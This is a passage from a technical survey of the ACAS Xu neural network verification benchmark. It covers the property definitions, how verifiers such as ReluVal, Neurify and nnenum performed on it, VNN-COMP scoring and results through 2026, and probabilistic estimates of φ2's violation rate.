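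Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, estimate how likely a network is to satisfy φ2 when its inputs follow a normal distribution. They describe an output as unsafe when COC has the minimal score, but it should be unsafe when COC has the maximal score. In the original networks, their version would forbid the system from recommending COC for a distant, slow intruder, which is nearly the opposite of what φ2 is for.

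The numbers from Li and colleagues fit the correct version better. For N(1,6), where the previous advisory is COC, they find a probability between 0.985 and 1 that the output is safe. If "unsafe" meant recommending COC, N(1,6) would almost never recommend it for such an intruder, which would be strange after a previous COC. The mistake is therefore probably only in the description, although their published code would be stronger evidence.

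NNV's tutorial says that the output constraints in a VNN-LIB file define the safety property, but in the competition's files they define its violation. It also describes the third input as the angle to the ownship relative to the intruder's heading. The bound ψ ≥ 3.10 in φ3 would then mean that the ownship is behind the intruder, so the intruder would be flying away. A comment in the code adds that COC is never selected if its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the other scores. That is true, but it would make COC the worst advisory everywhere in the region, which is much more than φ3 requires. It is enough for COC's lower bound to exceed the upper bound of one other score. These descriptions don't affect what NNV computes, because the program takes its bounds and conditions from the property file.

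## Why did later verifiers test themselves on this set?

Developers of later verifiers chose the ACAS Xu set largely because others had already used it. The networks and queries were public, results from earlier programs had been published, and a few instances were still unsolved. The networks also suited the new methods because they have only five inputs and 300 hidden units, few enough for a program to divide the input box into smaller boxes or follow every linear piece of the network. Neither approach works well on image classifiers.

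### Cutting up the input box

Wang, Pei and colleagues introduced ReluVal in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018). ReluVal replaces Reluplex's search with interval arithmetic, using the range of each input to calculate a range for every hidden unit and every score.

The ranges are safe but often too wide. Take f(x) = 2x − x for x between 0 and 1, where the true outputs run from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic puts 2x between 0 and 2 and x between 0 and 1, treats the two as unrelated, and concludes that the output lies between −1 and 2. Cutting the input range into N equal pieces and combining the results narrows this to

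−1/N to 1 + 1/N,

so ten pieces give −0.1 to 1.1. ReluVal also keeps each unit's formula in terms of the inputs for as long as it can, which in this example gives the exact answer without any cutting. It falls back on plain numbers when a hidden unit could be either active or inactive.

If the ranges for a box rule out a violation, ReluVal discards the box. Otherwise it runs the network on the box's middle point. If that point is not a counterexample, ReluVal halves the box along the input with the largest estimated influence on the output. Halving every input once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but would give 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for an image of 784 pixels.

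ReluVal can divide an input range finely when few inputs vary. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four inputs of N(4,1) and varied the distance from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal divided this range into 262,144 pieces and proved that the network recommends "strong right" at distances up to about 6,402 feet.

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) describe such methods as forms of branch and bound. They add layers to the network so that a single output turns negative where the property fails. The program computes a lower bound on this output over a box of inputs and drops the box if the bound is positive. Otherwise it tries some sample points, splits the box and repeats. Reluplex also fits this scheme, but it splits on hidden units instead of inputs.

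Their best program, BaBSB, estimates how much a cut along each input would improve the bound, then makes the most promising cut. The networks have five inputs, so it compares only five candidates. For each new box, it also recalculates the range of every hidden unit by solving linear programs, which is practical for 300 units. BaBSB averaged 1.81 seconds per box, compared with 0.30 seconds per subproblem for Reluplex, but it needed far fewer boxes than Reluplex needed subproblems. BaBSB solved 98.4 percent of 188 queries within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3 percent in two hours.

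Having few inputs does not by itself make cutting the input box better than splitting on hidden units. Bunel and colleagues found little difference between a program that always halved the longest side of the box and a similar one that split on hidden units. The larger gains came from choosing the cuts well and recalculating the bounds. But *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that, in the PyRAT verifier, cutting inputs clearly beat splitting hidden units on the ACAS Xu set.

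Marabou, the successor to Reluplex that Katz and colleagues published in 2019, has an optional mode that divides the input box before the search. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) found this mode faster than ordinary Marabou on φ1 and φ2. In a test by NNV's developers, it was slower on φ3, taking 111,880 seconds compared with ordinary Marabou's 19,466. Dividing the φ3 region probably gains little because it is already tiny, whereas the region for φ1 and φ2 leaves both angles free.

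ReluVal's developers soon ran into the limits of input cutting themselves. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, presented Neurify, which splits on hidden units so that it can handle networks with many inputs. It also loses less information at each undecided unit. With z for the unit's sum and l and u for its limits, as before, Neurify keeps the output v between two parallel lines:

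uz/(u − l) ≤ v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ten properties served mainly to compare Neurify with ReluVal and Reluplex. Neurify needed about a ninth of ReluVal's total time on them. It also checked a self-driving network with over 10,000 hidden units, far more than any ACAS Xu network has.

### Following every linear piece

NNV and nnenum use the star sets described earlier. In exact mode, they work through every linear piece of the network that the input region touches, which is practical only if there are few enough pieces. Both programs found 338,600 pieces for φ9.

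Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that having five inputs also keeps down the size of the linear programs that decide whether a unit needs a split. A star set describes a layer's values in terms of the network's inputs, so it needs only five directions even when the layer has 50 units.

*NNV* (2020) reports tests of φ3 and φ4 on all 45 networks. The exact method decided whether φ3 held for every network in 1,371 seconds, about 21 times faster than Reluplex. An approximate version, which covers all the pieces with one larger set instead of splitting, took 52 seconds but gave an answer for only 29 networks. A cruder approximation with zonotopes, a simpler kind of set, gave an answer for two.

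nnenum uses the same exact method as NNV with a series of improvements, and Bak and colleagues measured them one at a time on φ1 to φ4. With a limit of ten minutes per instance, a basic version that advanced all pieces through the network layer by layer solved about 90 of the 180 instances. Following one piece to the end before starting the next raised this to about 120, mainly because violations turned up sooner. Next, nnenum used zonotopes to rule out many splits without a linear program, and kept a sample point in each set to save further work. That brought the count to about 145. The final version, with more such savings and 12 parallel threads, solved all 180 on a laptop.

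Bak and colleagues could also run nnenum on image networks with thousands of units if the input region was small enough. But they consider the method unsuited to such networks because the number of pieces quickly becomes too large.

### Reasons that hold up, and one that doesn't

Bak and colleagues explain their choice most fully. They chose the set because other publications had used it widely and some of those publications' programs were public, which made it easier to compare results. Each paper that uses the set gives later papers more results to compare with, so the reason for using it grows stronger.

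Researchers could make such comparisons early on because the material was public. Bunel and colleagues used the released versions of Reluplex and Planet, another early verifier, and wrote software to convert between the two tools' formats. They then released their own code and data.

Bak and colleagues also valued the mix of safe and unsafe instances. If every property held, tests on the set would not reveal whether a program was weak at finding counterexamples. Planet, for example, solved none of the unsafe (SAT) instances in Bunel and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues used 40 violated properties to compare ReluVal with a standard attack that searches for counterexamples by following gradients. Starting from 50 random inputs, the attack found counterexamples for 24 of the properties, while ReluVal found them for all 40.

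The range of difficulty was just as useful. Reluplex had taken from seconds to days per instance and had left five unsolved. Even a weak program can solve some of the instances, and the hard ones help distinguish better programs. Bunel and colleagues wrote that the ACAS Xu networks, which are deeper than those in their other main test set, made it possible to see how well a method scales.

Published answers helped developers find errors, though nobody seems to have named those answers as a reason for choosing the set. Bak and colleagues call agreement between programs a good sanity check. Wang and colleagues found a disagreement and left φ2 on N(4,2) and N(5,3) out of their ReluVal tests, because Reluplex had returned false counterexamples there, which they traced to rounding.

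This probably explains the conflict over φ2 between the 2017 results and later ones. Later verifiers proved φ2 on only two of the networks with a previous turn, N(4,2) and N(3,3). N(5,3) has a confirmed violation, so "5_3" is probably a misprint for "3_3". Katz and colleagues had reported one proof among these networks, so their results can contain only one false counterexample. The second may have appeared when Wang and colleagues ran Reluplex again.

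Some published answers were less clear. Wang and colleagues write that ReluVal can provide formal guarantees for all 15 properties they tested, although φ2, φ7 and φ8 fail. They may have meant only that ReluVal reached an answer for each property, since their table lists times but not answers. Neurify's totals for the same properties, 141 satisfied and 37 violated, are consistent with a violation of φ7. Bak and colleagues explicitly report that nnenum found such a violation after exploring hundreds of millions of pieces.

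Developers also liked to present the set as a real application, and some of them claimed too much. *NNV* calls it one of two real-world case studies. Wang and colleagues write that ACAS Xu uses neural networks, that NASA and the FAA had tested it successfully, and that over 30,000 passenger and cargo aircraft were due to receive it. But ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, so that figure must belong to the wider ACAS X family. One flight-test report they cite is from 2015, a year before Julian and colleagues first proposed replacing the table with a neural network. The 45 networks do come from a real engineering problem, unlike networks built only for testing, but that doesn't mean aircraft depend on them.

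### How φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks became the norm

Papers that report results on ACAS Xu often tested different things:

| Program | Year | Properties and networks | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 2017 | φ1 to φ10 with the original exclusions | 171 |
| BaBSB | 2017 | queries released with Reluplex | 188 |
| ReluVal | 2018 | φ1 to φ10, with φ2 on only 34 networks, plus φ11 to φ15 | 176 |
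| Neurify | 2018 | φ1 to φ15 | 178 |
| Marabou | 2019 | φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks | 180 |
| NNV | 2020 | φ3 and φ4 on all 45 networks | 90 |
| nnenum | 2020 | φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, φ5 to φ10 on one each | 186 |

Bunel and colleagues don't explain their total of 188. They probably counted some properties more than once, because Reluplex needed separate searches for properties with several alternatives. Counting every alternative of φ5 to φ10 would give 190. They also used a subset of 20 queries to compare how often each program had to split.

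NNV's developers also ran a quicker comparison on φ1 to φ4 with smaller input regions. A result for "property 1" could therefore refer to a different region as well as different networks. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) also tested two properties on all 45 networks, with a limit of 20 hours per check.

Wang and colleagues' five additions mostly vary the original properties:

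- **φ11** uses the region and network of φ5 but requires only that strong right score lower than COC.
- **φ12** requires N(3,3) to recommend COC everywhere in the φ1 region.
- **φ13** requires N(1,1) to recommend COC when both aircraft are slow and at least 60,000 feet apart.
- **φ14** extends φ5 to N(4,1) and N(5,1), where the previous advisory was a strong turn.
- **φ15** is the mirror image of φ14, with the intruder on the right and strong left required.

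φ11 adds no new guarantee, because φ5 already implies it. It does show how much the output condition affects the running time. Reluplex took 4,395 seconds to compare strong right with COC alone and 23,213 seconds to compare it with all four rivals.

Neurify's 178 checks consist of the original 171 and seven new ones, at least one of which seems to fail. If the original checks split into 135 proofs and 36 violations, as later results show, one of Neurify's 37 violations must come from the new checks. It is probably φ12. ReluVal settled φ12 in a tenth of a second, which would be surprisingly fast for a proof, since proving φ12 would also prove φ2 on N(3,3), one of the harder instances.

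Testing φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks became the lasting norm with the Marabou paper. Katz and colleagues had excluded some networks from φ2, φ3 and φ4 in 2017, but according to Bak and colleagues, they included them all in the Marabou paper. Bak and colleagues cite this as their reason for doing the same, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) cites the same precedent for its 186 instances.

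A full grid of four properties and 45 networks is easy to describe and run, with no exclusions to remember. It also added φ3 and φ4 on N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9), where a network that violates the property is probably giving sensible advice.

The Marabou software also helped spread the grid. *DeepCDCL* (2024) describes its test set as 45 networks with four specifications taken from the Marabou tool. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) also uses 45 networks and four properties, to test a version of Marabou that produces proofs a separate program can check. The norm never became universal. For example, *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) compares methods on a single property.

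### What the differences did to comparisons

Leaving out a property can change which program looks best. nnenum did clearly worse than Neurify on φ1, where the outputs are so far from the limit that a rough estimate is enough for a proof. Bak and colleagues call the property strange and note that N(1,1)'s score for COC always stays below 1, while the limit is 1,500. If that 1 is a scaled score, the matching limit is about 3.99, which is much closer but still loose. On φ2 to φ4 alone, nnenum was faster than Neurify on instances that took more than about two seconds.

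The NNV tests used φ3 and φ4 and left out the properties that had taken the most time. When Wang and colleagues ran Reluplex on the ten original properties, φ3 and φ4 took about 4 percent of the total time. φ2 alone took two thirds of ReluVal's time and 86 percent of Neurify's.

The same program could produce very different times on the same property. The table below gives total times in seconds. The Reluplex and ReluVal papers used 42 networks, and the NNV paper used 45.

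| Program | Measured by the developers of | φ3 | φ4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Reluplex | 28,156 | 12,475 |
| Reluplex | ReluVal | 35,040 | 13,920 |
| Reluplex | NNV | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| ReluVal | ReluVal | 19,019 | 442 |
| ReluVal | NNV | 416 | 27 |
| NNV, exact method | NNV | 1,371 | 470 |

Reluplex's times agree fairly well, but ReluVal's differ by a factor of 46 on φ3. The three extra networks cannot explain this difference, because they could only add time. NNV's developers may have used a newer version of ReluVal or different settings. In the direct comparison, ReluVal was three times faster than NNV on φ3. Using the time from ReluVal's own paper instead would have made NNV appear 14 times faster.

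Average speedups are no more reliable. Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but on the original ten properties the factor ranged from about 1 on φ2 to over 4,700 on φ6. By total time on those ten, ReluVal was only about six times faster. The Neurify paper gives 5,000 as the average speedup over Reluplex in its introduction but as the maximum in its section on experiments. By total time on the ten properties, Neurify was about 59 times faster. Reluplex did not finish φ1 or φ7, so the true factors by total time are higher for both ReluVal and Neurify.

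One entry in the ReluVal table also looks like a timeout recorded as an answer. It gives Reluplex's time on φ8 as 43,200.01 seconds, almost exactly 12 hours. Katz and colleagues' original run took 40,102 seconds. On the other single-network properties where Wang and colleagues' Reluplex runs finished, they took 17 to 22 percent longer than the originals. At that rate, φ8 would have taken at least 13 hours.

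Wang and colleagues' appendix gives the range of θ in φ9 as 0.7 to π, apparently copied from φ10, instead of −0.4 to −0.14. The error is probably only in the printed text. Their Reluplex run on φ9 was 17 percent slower than the original, in line with the steady difference noted above, as expected with the correct bounds.

Results also depend on time limits and hardware. Reluplex settled 97 percent of its checks in 2017, when some runs lasted days, but only 79 percent of Bunel and colleagues' queries under a two-hour limit. The journal version of their study, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), warns that Reluplex used the free linear solver GLPK while the new programs used Gurobi, which may be faster. Unlike Reluplex, ReluVal ran in parallel.

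A program can also be tuned to a single instance. In 2020, ERAN supported only φ9 among the ten properties, and its code split the φ9 region into 6,300 parts before the analysis began. Bak and colleagues point out that ERAN's running time excludes the time someone spent finding this number. nnenum was still faster than ERAN on φ9. NNV uses the same basic method as nnenum but took about 150 times as long. If only NNV and ERAN had been compared, following every piece would have looked like the weaker approach.

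Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their improvements too closely to the ACAS Xu set. They argue that the networks are similar in size and number of inputs to others used for control, and add that their measurements already took more than five days.

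## How did the set become a fixed part of VNN-COMP?

ACAS Xu has been in VNN-COMP since the first edition in 2020, although its place in the 2022 edition is uncertain. It had the same form in 2026 as in 2021, with 186 instances and a time limit of 116 seconds each. The best programs solved 185 instances in 2021 and all 186 in 2024 and 2026.

### From a friendly comparison to a common test

Bak and colleagues describe the 2020 edition as a friendly competition. The participants tested their own programs and reported their results side by side. ACAS Xu was one of the shared tests. Because the hardware was not standardized, a shorter running time could mean a better method or just a faster computer.

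In 2021 the organizers ran every program themselves on rented Amazon machines that cost about three dollars an hour. Each team could choose a machine with a strong processor or one with a graphics card. ACAS Xu was one of the eight benchmarks that counted toward the ranking.

ACAS Xu was also the only benchmark that all twelve teams entered. Its networks contain only weighted sums and ReLU functions. Other benchmarks that year used pooling layers, residual connections or sigmoid functions, which some programs could not handle. RPM, a Stanford program that computes exactly which inputs lead to an unsafe output, competed only on ACAS Xu.

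Bak and colleagues used ACAS Xu and an image-classification benchmark, CIFAR2020, to compare the first two editions. They saw clear gains in speed and scalability but could not tell how much came from better hardware.

### Where the 116 seconds come from

The 186 instances are four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each (4 × 45 + 6). The time limits of all instances in a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, or 21,600 seconds. ACAS Xu gives every instance the same limit, and 116 is the largest whole number of seconds that fits:

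186 × 116 = 21,576 seconds ≈ 5.99 hours

The rules also allow different time limits within a benchmark, so the hard instances could have had more time and the easy ones less. If the benchmark had used only the 171 original pairs, each could have had 126 seconds.

The 116-second limit is strict by the standards of 2017, when Reluplex averaged about five minutes per network on φ4, the property it solved fastest.

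The organizers correct for each program's start-up time, because loading standard software and gaining access to a graphics card can take about five seconds, while some ACAS Xu instances take less than one. They run each program on trivial networks and treat its shortest time as overhead. In 2026 the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, a program from the University of New South Wales.

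The benchmark's description has barely changed either. Ladner and colleagues repeat the 2021 text almost word for word, including the remark that "this year" the time limit is around two minutes. ACAS Xu is also the only benchmark described in the 2026 report with no named proposer.

### How speed decided the 2021 ranking

In 2021 a program earned 10 points for a correct proof and lost 100 for a wrong answer. A correctly reported violation earned 10 points if it was hard to find, but only 1 if random tests or a simple attack had already found it. The fastest program on each instance received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1.

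| Program | Proved | Refuted | Solved | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 138 | 47 | 185 | 1,910 |
| VeriNet | 138 | 47 | 185 | 1,852 |
| Marabou | 137 | 46 | 183 | 1,809 |
| OVAL | 138 | 47 | 185 | 1,794 |
| Venus | 138 | 46 | 184 | 1,778 |
| α,β-CROWN | 138 | 47 | 185 | 1,732 |
| ERAN | 125 | 46 | 171 | 1,506 |
| Debona | 84 | 42 | 126 | 1,086 |
| RPM | 28 | 44 | 72 | 486 |
| NNV | 29 | 0 | 29 | 348 |
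| DNNF | 0 | 41 | 41 | 182 |
| random search | 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| NV.jl | 45 | 9 | 54 | −23 |

Four programs solved 185 instances, yet their points range from 1,732 to 1,910. The whole difference comes from the time bonus. Random search found 28 violations and earned 28 points, so those 28 were the easy ones, and the other 19 were worth 10 points each. Without bonuses, solving 185 instances was worth

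138 × 10 + 28 × 1 + 19 × 10 = 1,598 points.

α,β-CROWN was fastest on 67 instances, which added 134 points. nnenum was fastest on 155 and second fastest on 2, which added 312. Marabou solved two fewer instances than α,β-CROWN but finished three places higher.

For the bonus, any time below one second counted as one second, and times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal, so several programs could share first place on an instance.

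The organizers scale each benchmark so that its best program gets 100, then add up the results. α,β-CROWN came first overall with 779.7 out of a possible 800, although it was sixth on ACAS Xu. nnenum, which came first on ACAS Xu, entered few of the other benchmarks and came eighth overall.

### The editions from 2022 to 2025

The main evidence about 2022 is the benchmark's current file name, acasxu_2023. Two other benchmarks are called collins_rul_cnn_2022 and vggnet16_2022. If the number is the year a benchmark entered in its present form, someone resubmitted ACAS Xu in 2023, perhaps because the 2022 edition had left it out or had not counted it.

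But the year in its name doesn't prove that ACAS Xu missed a year. The benchmark cifar100_2024 comes from the 2022 edition, and it may have received its new label because its proposers kept only two of its four original networks. ACAS Xu could have received a new label for a similar reason.

The 2023 edition included ACAS Xu with the usual 186 instances. In 2024 α,β-CROWN solved all of them, whereas the leaders in 2021 had missed one proof.

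In 2025 eight teams submitted programs and one withdrew. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists ACAS Xu among the benchmarks that CORA and nnenum entered. ACAS Xu counted toward the scores, as did every benchmark that year. The organizers also dropped the time bonus, so a correct answer after 115 seconds now earns as much as one after a tenth of a second.

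### How the participants choose the benchmarks

Since 2024 the competition has had two tracks, and the participants vote on which benchmarks go in each. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote to score it. If it gets fewer votes, but at least one, it goes to the extended track, which has its own ranking. A benchmark with no votes would not be scored, but this did not happen in 2025 or 2026.

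| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular track | 16 benchmarks | 24 benchmarks |
| Extended track | 9 benchmarks | 6 benchmarks |

ACAS Xu was in the regular track in 2026, and the voting rule probably helps keep it there. Developers have a reason to vote for benchmarks that their own programs can handle, and every program in the 2026 competition could handle ACAS Xu. Fewer developers have that reason to vote for a benchmark with an unusual type of network, even if it would test the strongest programs better.

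The set's influence on the final ranking has nonetheless shrunk. Each benchmark is worth at most 100 points, however many instances it has, so ACAS Xu made up an eighth of the possible total in 2021 and one twenty-fourth of the regular track's possible total in 2026.

### The 2026 results

Eleven teams submitted thirteen programs in 2026. Their results on ACAS Xu were:

| Program | Reported as holding | Refuted | Solved | Wrong answers | Points |
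|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 1,860 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 1,860 |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 | 1,860 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 | 0 | 1,840 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 | 0 | 1,830 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 | 0 | 1,790 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 | 0 | 1,770 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 | 1 | 1,680 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 157 | 0 | 1,570 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 178 | 3 | 1,330 |
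| n2v | 80 | 38 | 118 | 0 | 1,180 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 | 0 | 920 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 85 | 46 | −6,050 |

Without a time bonus, the top three programs tied. They finished well before the time limit even on hard instances. Vibecheck took 18.1 seconds to prove φ2 on N(3,3), and PyRAT took 25.4 seconds on N(4,2).

Vibecheck is the newcomer among the three. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who also entered nnenum, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second in the regular track overall, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0.

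The programs just below the top missed only a few instances. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, did not prove φ2 on N(3,3) or φ6. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, proved every instance that holds but missed the violations of φ2 on N(1,5) and N(5,3) and of φ7.

Two low-ranked programs show how much of the set simple methods can solve. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then estimates the range of the outputs for the whole input region. It never splits a problem into cases, and it gives up if the estimate is too rough. It still solved 92 instances, almost half. All 54 of its proofs were of φ3 and φ4, whose input regions are tiny. All 80 proofs by n2v, a new Python successor to NNV, were also of φ3 and φ4.

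NNV improved the most of the programs that competed in both 2021 and 2026, from 29 solved instances to 177. In 2021 it reported no violations. It now runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs before attempting a proof, and in 2026 it found all 47 violations.

Tools also earn more points for refuting properties than they used to. In 2021 the 47 violations were worth 218 points before bonuses, because 28 of them earned only one point each. In 2026 they were worth 470, a quarter of all points on the benchmark. SuperSimple and n2v each earned 380 points from counterexamples.

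### What a wrong answer costs

A correct answer now earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. A timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown" scores zero.

nnenum solved as many instances as NeuralSAT but gave one wrong answer, on φ2 for N(1,5). This put it behind Bright and NNV, which had solved fewer. In 2021 nnenum had correctly reported every known violation, including this one. The 2026 results do not show whether it claimed a false proof this time or supplied an invalid counterexample.

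ACT's three errors were to report violations of φ5, φ9 and φ10, all of which hold. Each property's file joins four alternatives with "or". ACT may have mishandled the "or", although Ladner and colleagues do not give a cause.

Agate had the worst result for a fairly harmless reason. David Shriver, who also worked on DNNV, entered it as an early version of a new verifier. A last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. Agate's search had found violations on 46 of the 47 failing instances, so its verdicts were right, but each one cost 150 points:

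85 × 10 − 46 × 150 = −6,050

A negative total counts as zero for the benchmark, which limited the damage. But the bug in Agate hurt its results on every benchmark, and Agate finished the regular track with zero points.

### The case of answers without proofs

The penalty discourages guessing, but it does not rule it out. If a program believes with probability p that a property holds, answering UNSAT has a positive expected score when

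10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

which means p > 0.9375. Answering UNSAT on every ACAS Xu instance would be a disaster, since only about 75 percent of them hold:

139 × 10 − 47 × 150 = −5,660

A guess looks better after a failed search for a counterexample. Suppose a program finds 42 of the 47 violations and answers UNSAT on the other 144 instances. It would be right on 139 of them, or 96.5 percent, and its total would be

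42 × 10 + 139 × 10 − 5 × 150 = 1,060 points,

compared with 420 for the counterexamples alone.

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, is similar but more careful. It treats the network as a black box, samples many inputs, and searches for the highest and lowest outputs. If a violation would need outputs outside the range it found, it answers UNSAT. The true range may be wider, so Das describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

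This worked well on ACAS Xu, where all 115 of SobolBox's UNSAT answers were correct and earned as many points as actual proofs would have. SobolBox ranked above ACT, which had solved 21 more instances but made three mistakes. On cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks, SobolBox gave two wrong answers out of 21 instances, which made its total score negative.

A weakness of the scoring is that an UNSAT answer stands unless someone else finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs for these answers is a longer-term goal.

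### The counterexample rule and its reasons

In 2021, when programs did not yet have to supply counterexamples, the organizers considered settling disagreements by majority vote but chose to penalize a program only when its answer differed from all the others. They ignored an instance if at least two programs gave each answer, or if only two programs answered and they disagreed. The choice of rule could change whether ERAN or OVAL took third place overall.

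A program that reports a violation now has to supply the input that causes it. The organizers ignore any output values supplied with the input, because these were sometimes missing or different from what the standard software computes. They run the network on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card to make their check repeatable.

Since 2026, the input must also meet the property's bounds exactly. A counterexample whose outputs miss by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot overturn another program's proof.

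ACAS Xu illustrates why a tolerance on the inputs was a problem. A tolerance of 0.0001 on the scaled inputs would shift a distance limit by about 6 feet and an angle limit by about 0.0006 radians. φ4 requires the two headings to be identical, so its region has no width in that dimension, and any tolerance would admit encounters that the property does not cover.

The tolerance on the outputs only allows for rounding. For ACAS Xu, it corresponds to about 0.04 on the original scale of the scores.

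### Disputed answers on ACAS Xu

Programs have disagreed about ACAS Xu instances in at least two editions. In 2021 NV.jl stood alone on five instances, and its score shows that all five were on this benchmark. It had 450 points for proofs, and its nine violations were worth 27 points if seven were easy and two were hard. Five penalties of 100 then give exactly its total:

450 + 27 − 500 = −23

The leading programs received full credit for every instance they solved, so none of their other answers on ACAS Xu led to a penalty or a canceled instance.

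In 2026 ACT reported violations of φ5, φ9 and φ10 that other programs had ruled out. It had no valid counterexample for any of them, so the proofs stood. Seven other programs found valid counterexamples on N(1,5), which settled the answer there despite nnenum's error. In the 46 cases where Agate was penalized, the other programs agreed with it that the properties fail.

Neither edition left two credible answers to the same instance.

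## What is the set used for now that leading verifiers solve all of it?

Three programs solved all 186 instances in 2026, so researchers have started to ask the same networks harder questions. Some measure how much of a region violates a property, and others produce proofs that a second program can check or turn the old instances into more difficult ones. Developers also use the set for teaching and for catching bugs. (Researchers later wrote a separate set of ten closed-loop properties for the same networks, which should not be confused with φ1 to φ10.)

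### How much of a region violates φ2

A verifier returns SAT whether COC is the worst advisory at a single point in the region or at every point. The violation rate, which is the probability that an input drawn at random from the region breaks the property, distinguishes these cases.

A program can compute lower and upper bounds on this rate by splitting the input region into boxes. For example, the small network from the first section outputs y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and the property is that y is at most 0.7, the true violation rate is 30 percent.

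1. Cut the range into four equal pieces. The two middle pieces satisfy the property everywhere, and the two outer ones are mixed. The rate lies between 0 and 50 percent.
2. Halve the outer pieces. The parts beyond 0.75 and −0.75 violate the property everywhere and make up 25 percent of the range. The rate lies between 25 and 50 percent.
3. Halve the two pieces that are still mixed. The parts closer to zero satisfy the property, which leaves 25 to 37.5 percent.

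The limits are valid at every step, so the program can stop at any time and still give a correct answer.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, applied this approach to φ2. Their program processes many boxes at once, starting with the most probable ones, and uses a bounding method called CROWN to decide whether a box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. With every input in the region equally likely, it gave these limits:

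| | N(4,3) | N(4,9) | N(5,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Limits after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Limits after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

The exact rates come from an older program, ProVe_SLR, which ran on more powerful hardware. Boetius and colleagues used a desktop computer without a graphics card.

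Boetius and colleagues also compared their program with ε-ProVe, which uses samples to compute an upper limit that is correct with 99.9 percent confidence. For N(4,3), ε-ProVe took 65 seconds to compute a limit of 3.61 percent, while their program reached a guaranteed limit of 2.92 percent in 10 seconds. However, their program produced a tighter limit in less time in only 13 of 36 cases, so sampling is still often the quicker way to get a rough answer.

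The rates help explain why verifiers find most φ2 violations so quickly. At a rate of 1.43 percent, 100 random inputs have a 76 percent chance of including a counterexample. At 0.15 percent, the chance is 14 percent with 100 inputs and 95 percent with 2,000, which an ACAS Xu network can process almost instantly.

They are also relevant to the unsettled question of why φ2 fails. Katz and colleagues blamed the networks' bias toward repeating the previous advisory. Such a general bias should make COC rank lower throughout the region, yet on these three networks COC is the worst advisory in at most about 2 percent of it. The table's penalty for ending an alert early applies only within about four degrees of a collision course, a strip that covers about 2.2 percent of the φ2 region. The violation rates are of that size or smaller, as expected if the violations lie inside this strip. But similar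 size doesn't establish that they do, and plotting the violating boxes would be a better test.

### When some encounters are more likely than others

Real encounters are not spread evenly over a region. Li and colleagues draw the inputs from a normal distribution instead, so their results are not comparable with the rates above. (Their description of φ2 contains the error in wording discussed earlier.)

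Their method tries to cut the input space along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. It runs the network on random inputs, keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the boundary, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so each leaf is a box. CROWN then checks the boxes, and the method repeats these steps on the undecided box with the highest probability.

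For N(1,6), Li and colleagues bounded the probability of satisfying the property between 0.9847 and 1.0000 in 47 seconds on a graphics card. ProbStar, which tracks the linear pieces of the network, gave 0.9337 to 0.9972 in 316 seconds on ordinary processors. Li and colleagues' interval is about four times narrower, but only ProbStar's excludes a zero probability of violation. If both intervals are correct, the true value lies where they overlap, so the probability of a violation is between 0.28 and 1.53 percent. Li and colleagues' interval was narrower on all nine networks they tested, but ProbStar's upper limit was lower on eight of them and equal on the ninth.

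N(1,6) is also the most favorable of the nine networks, with the narrowest interval and the shortest running time. Li and colleagues tried 250 combinations of settings on this network and property, then used the best one for the other networks. On N(3,7), the interval was five times as wide and the run took 386 seconds.

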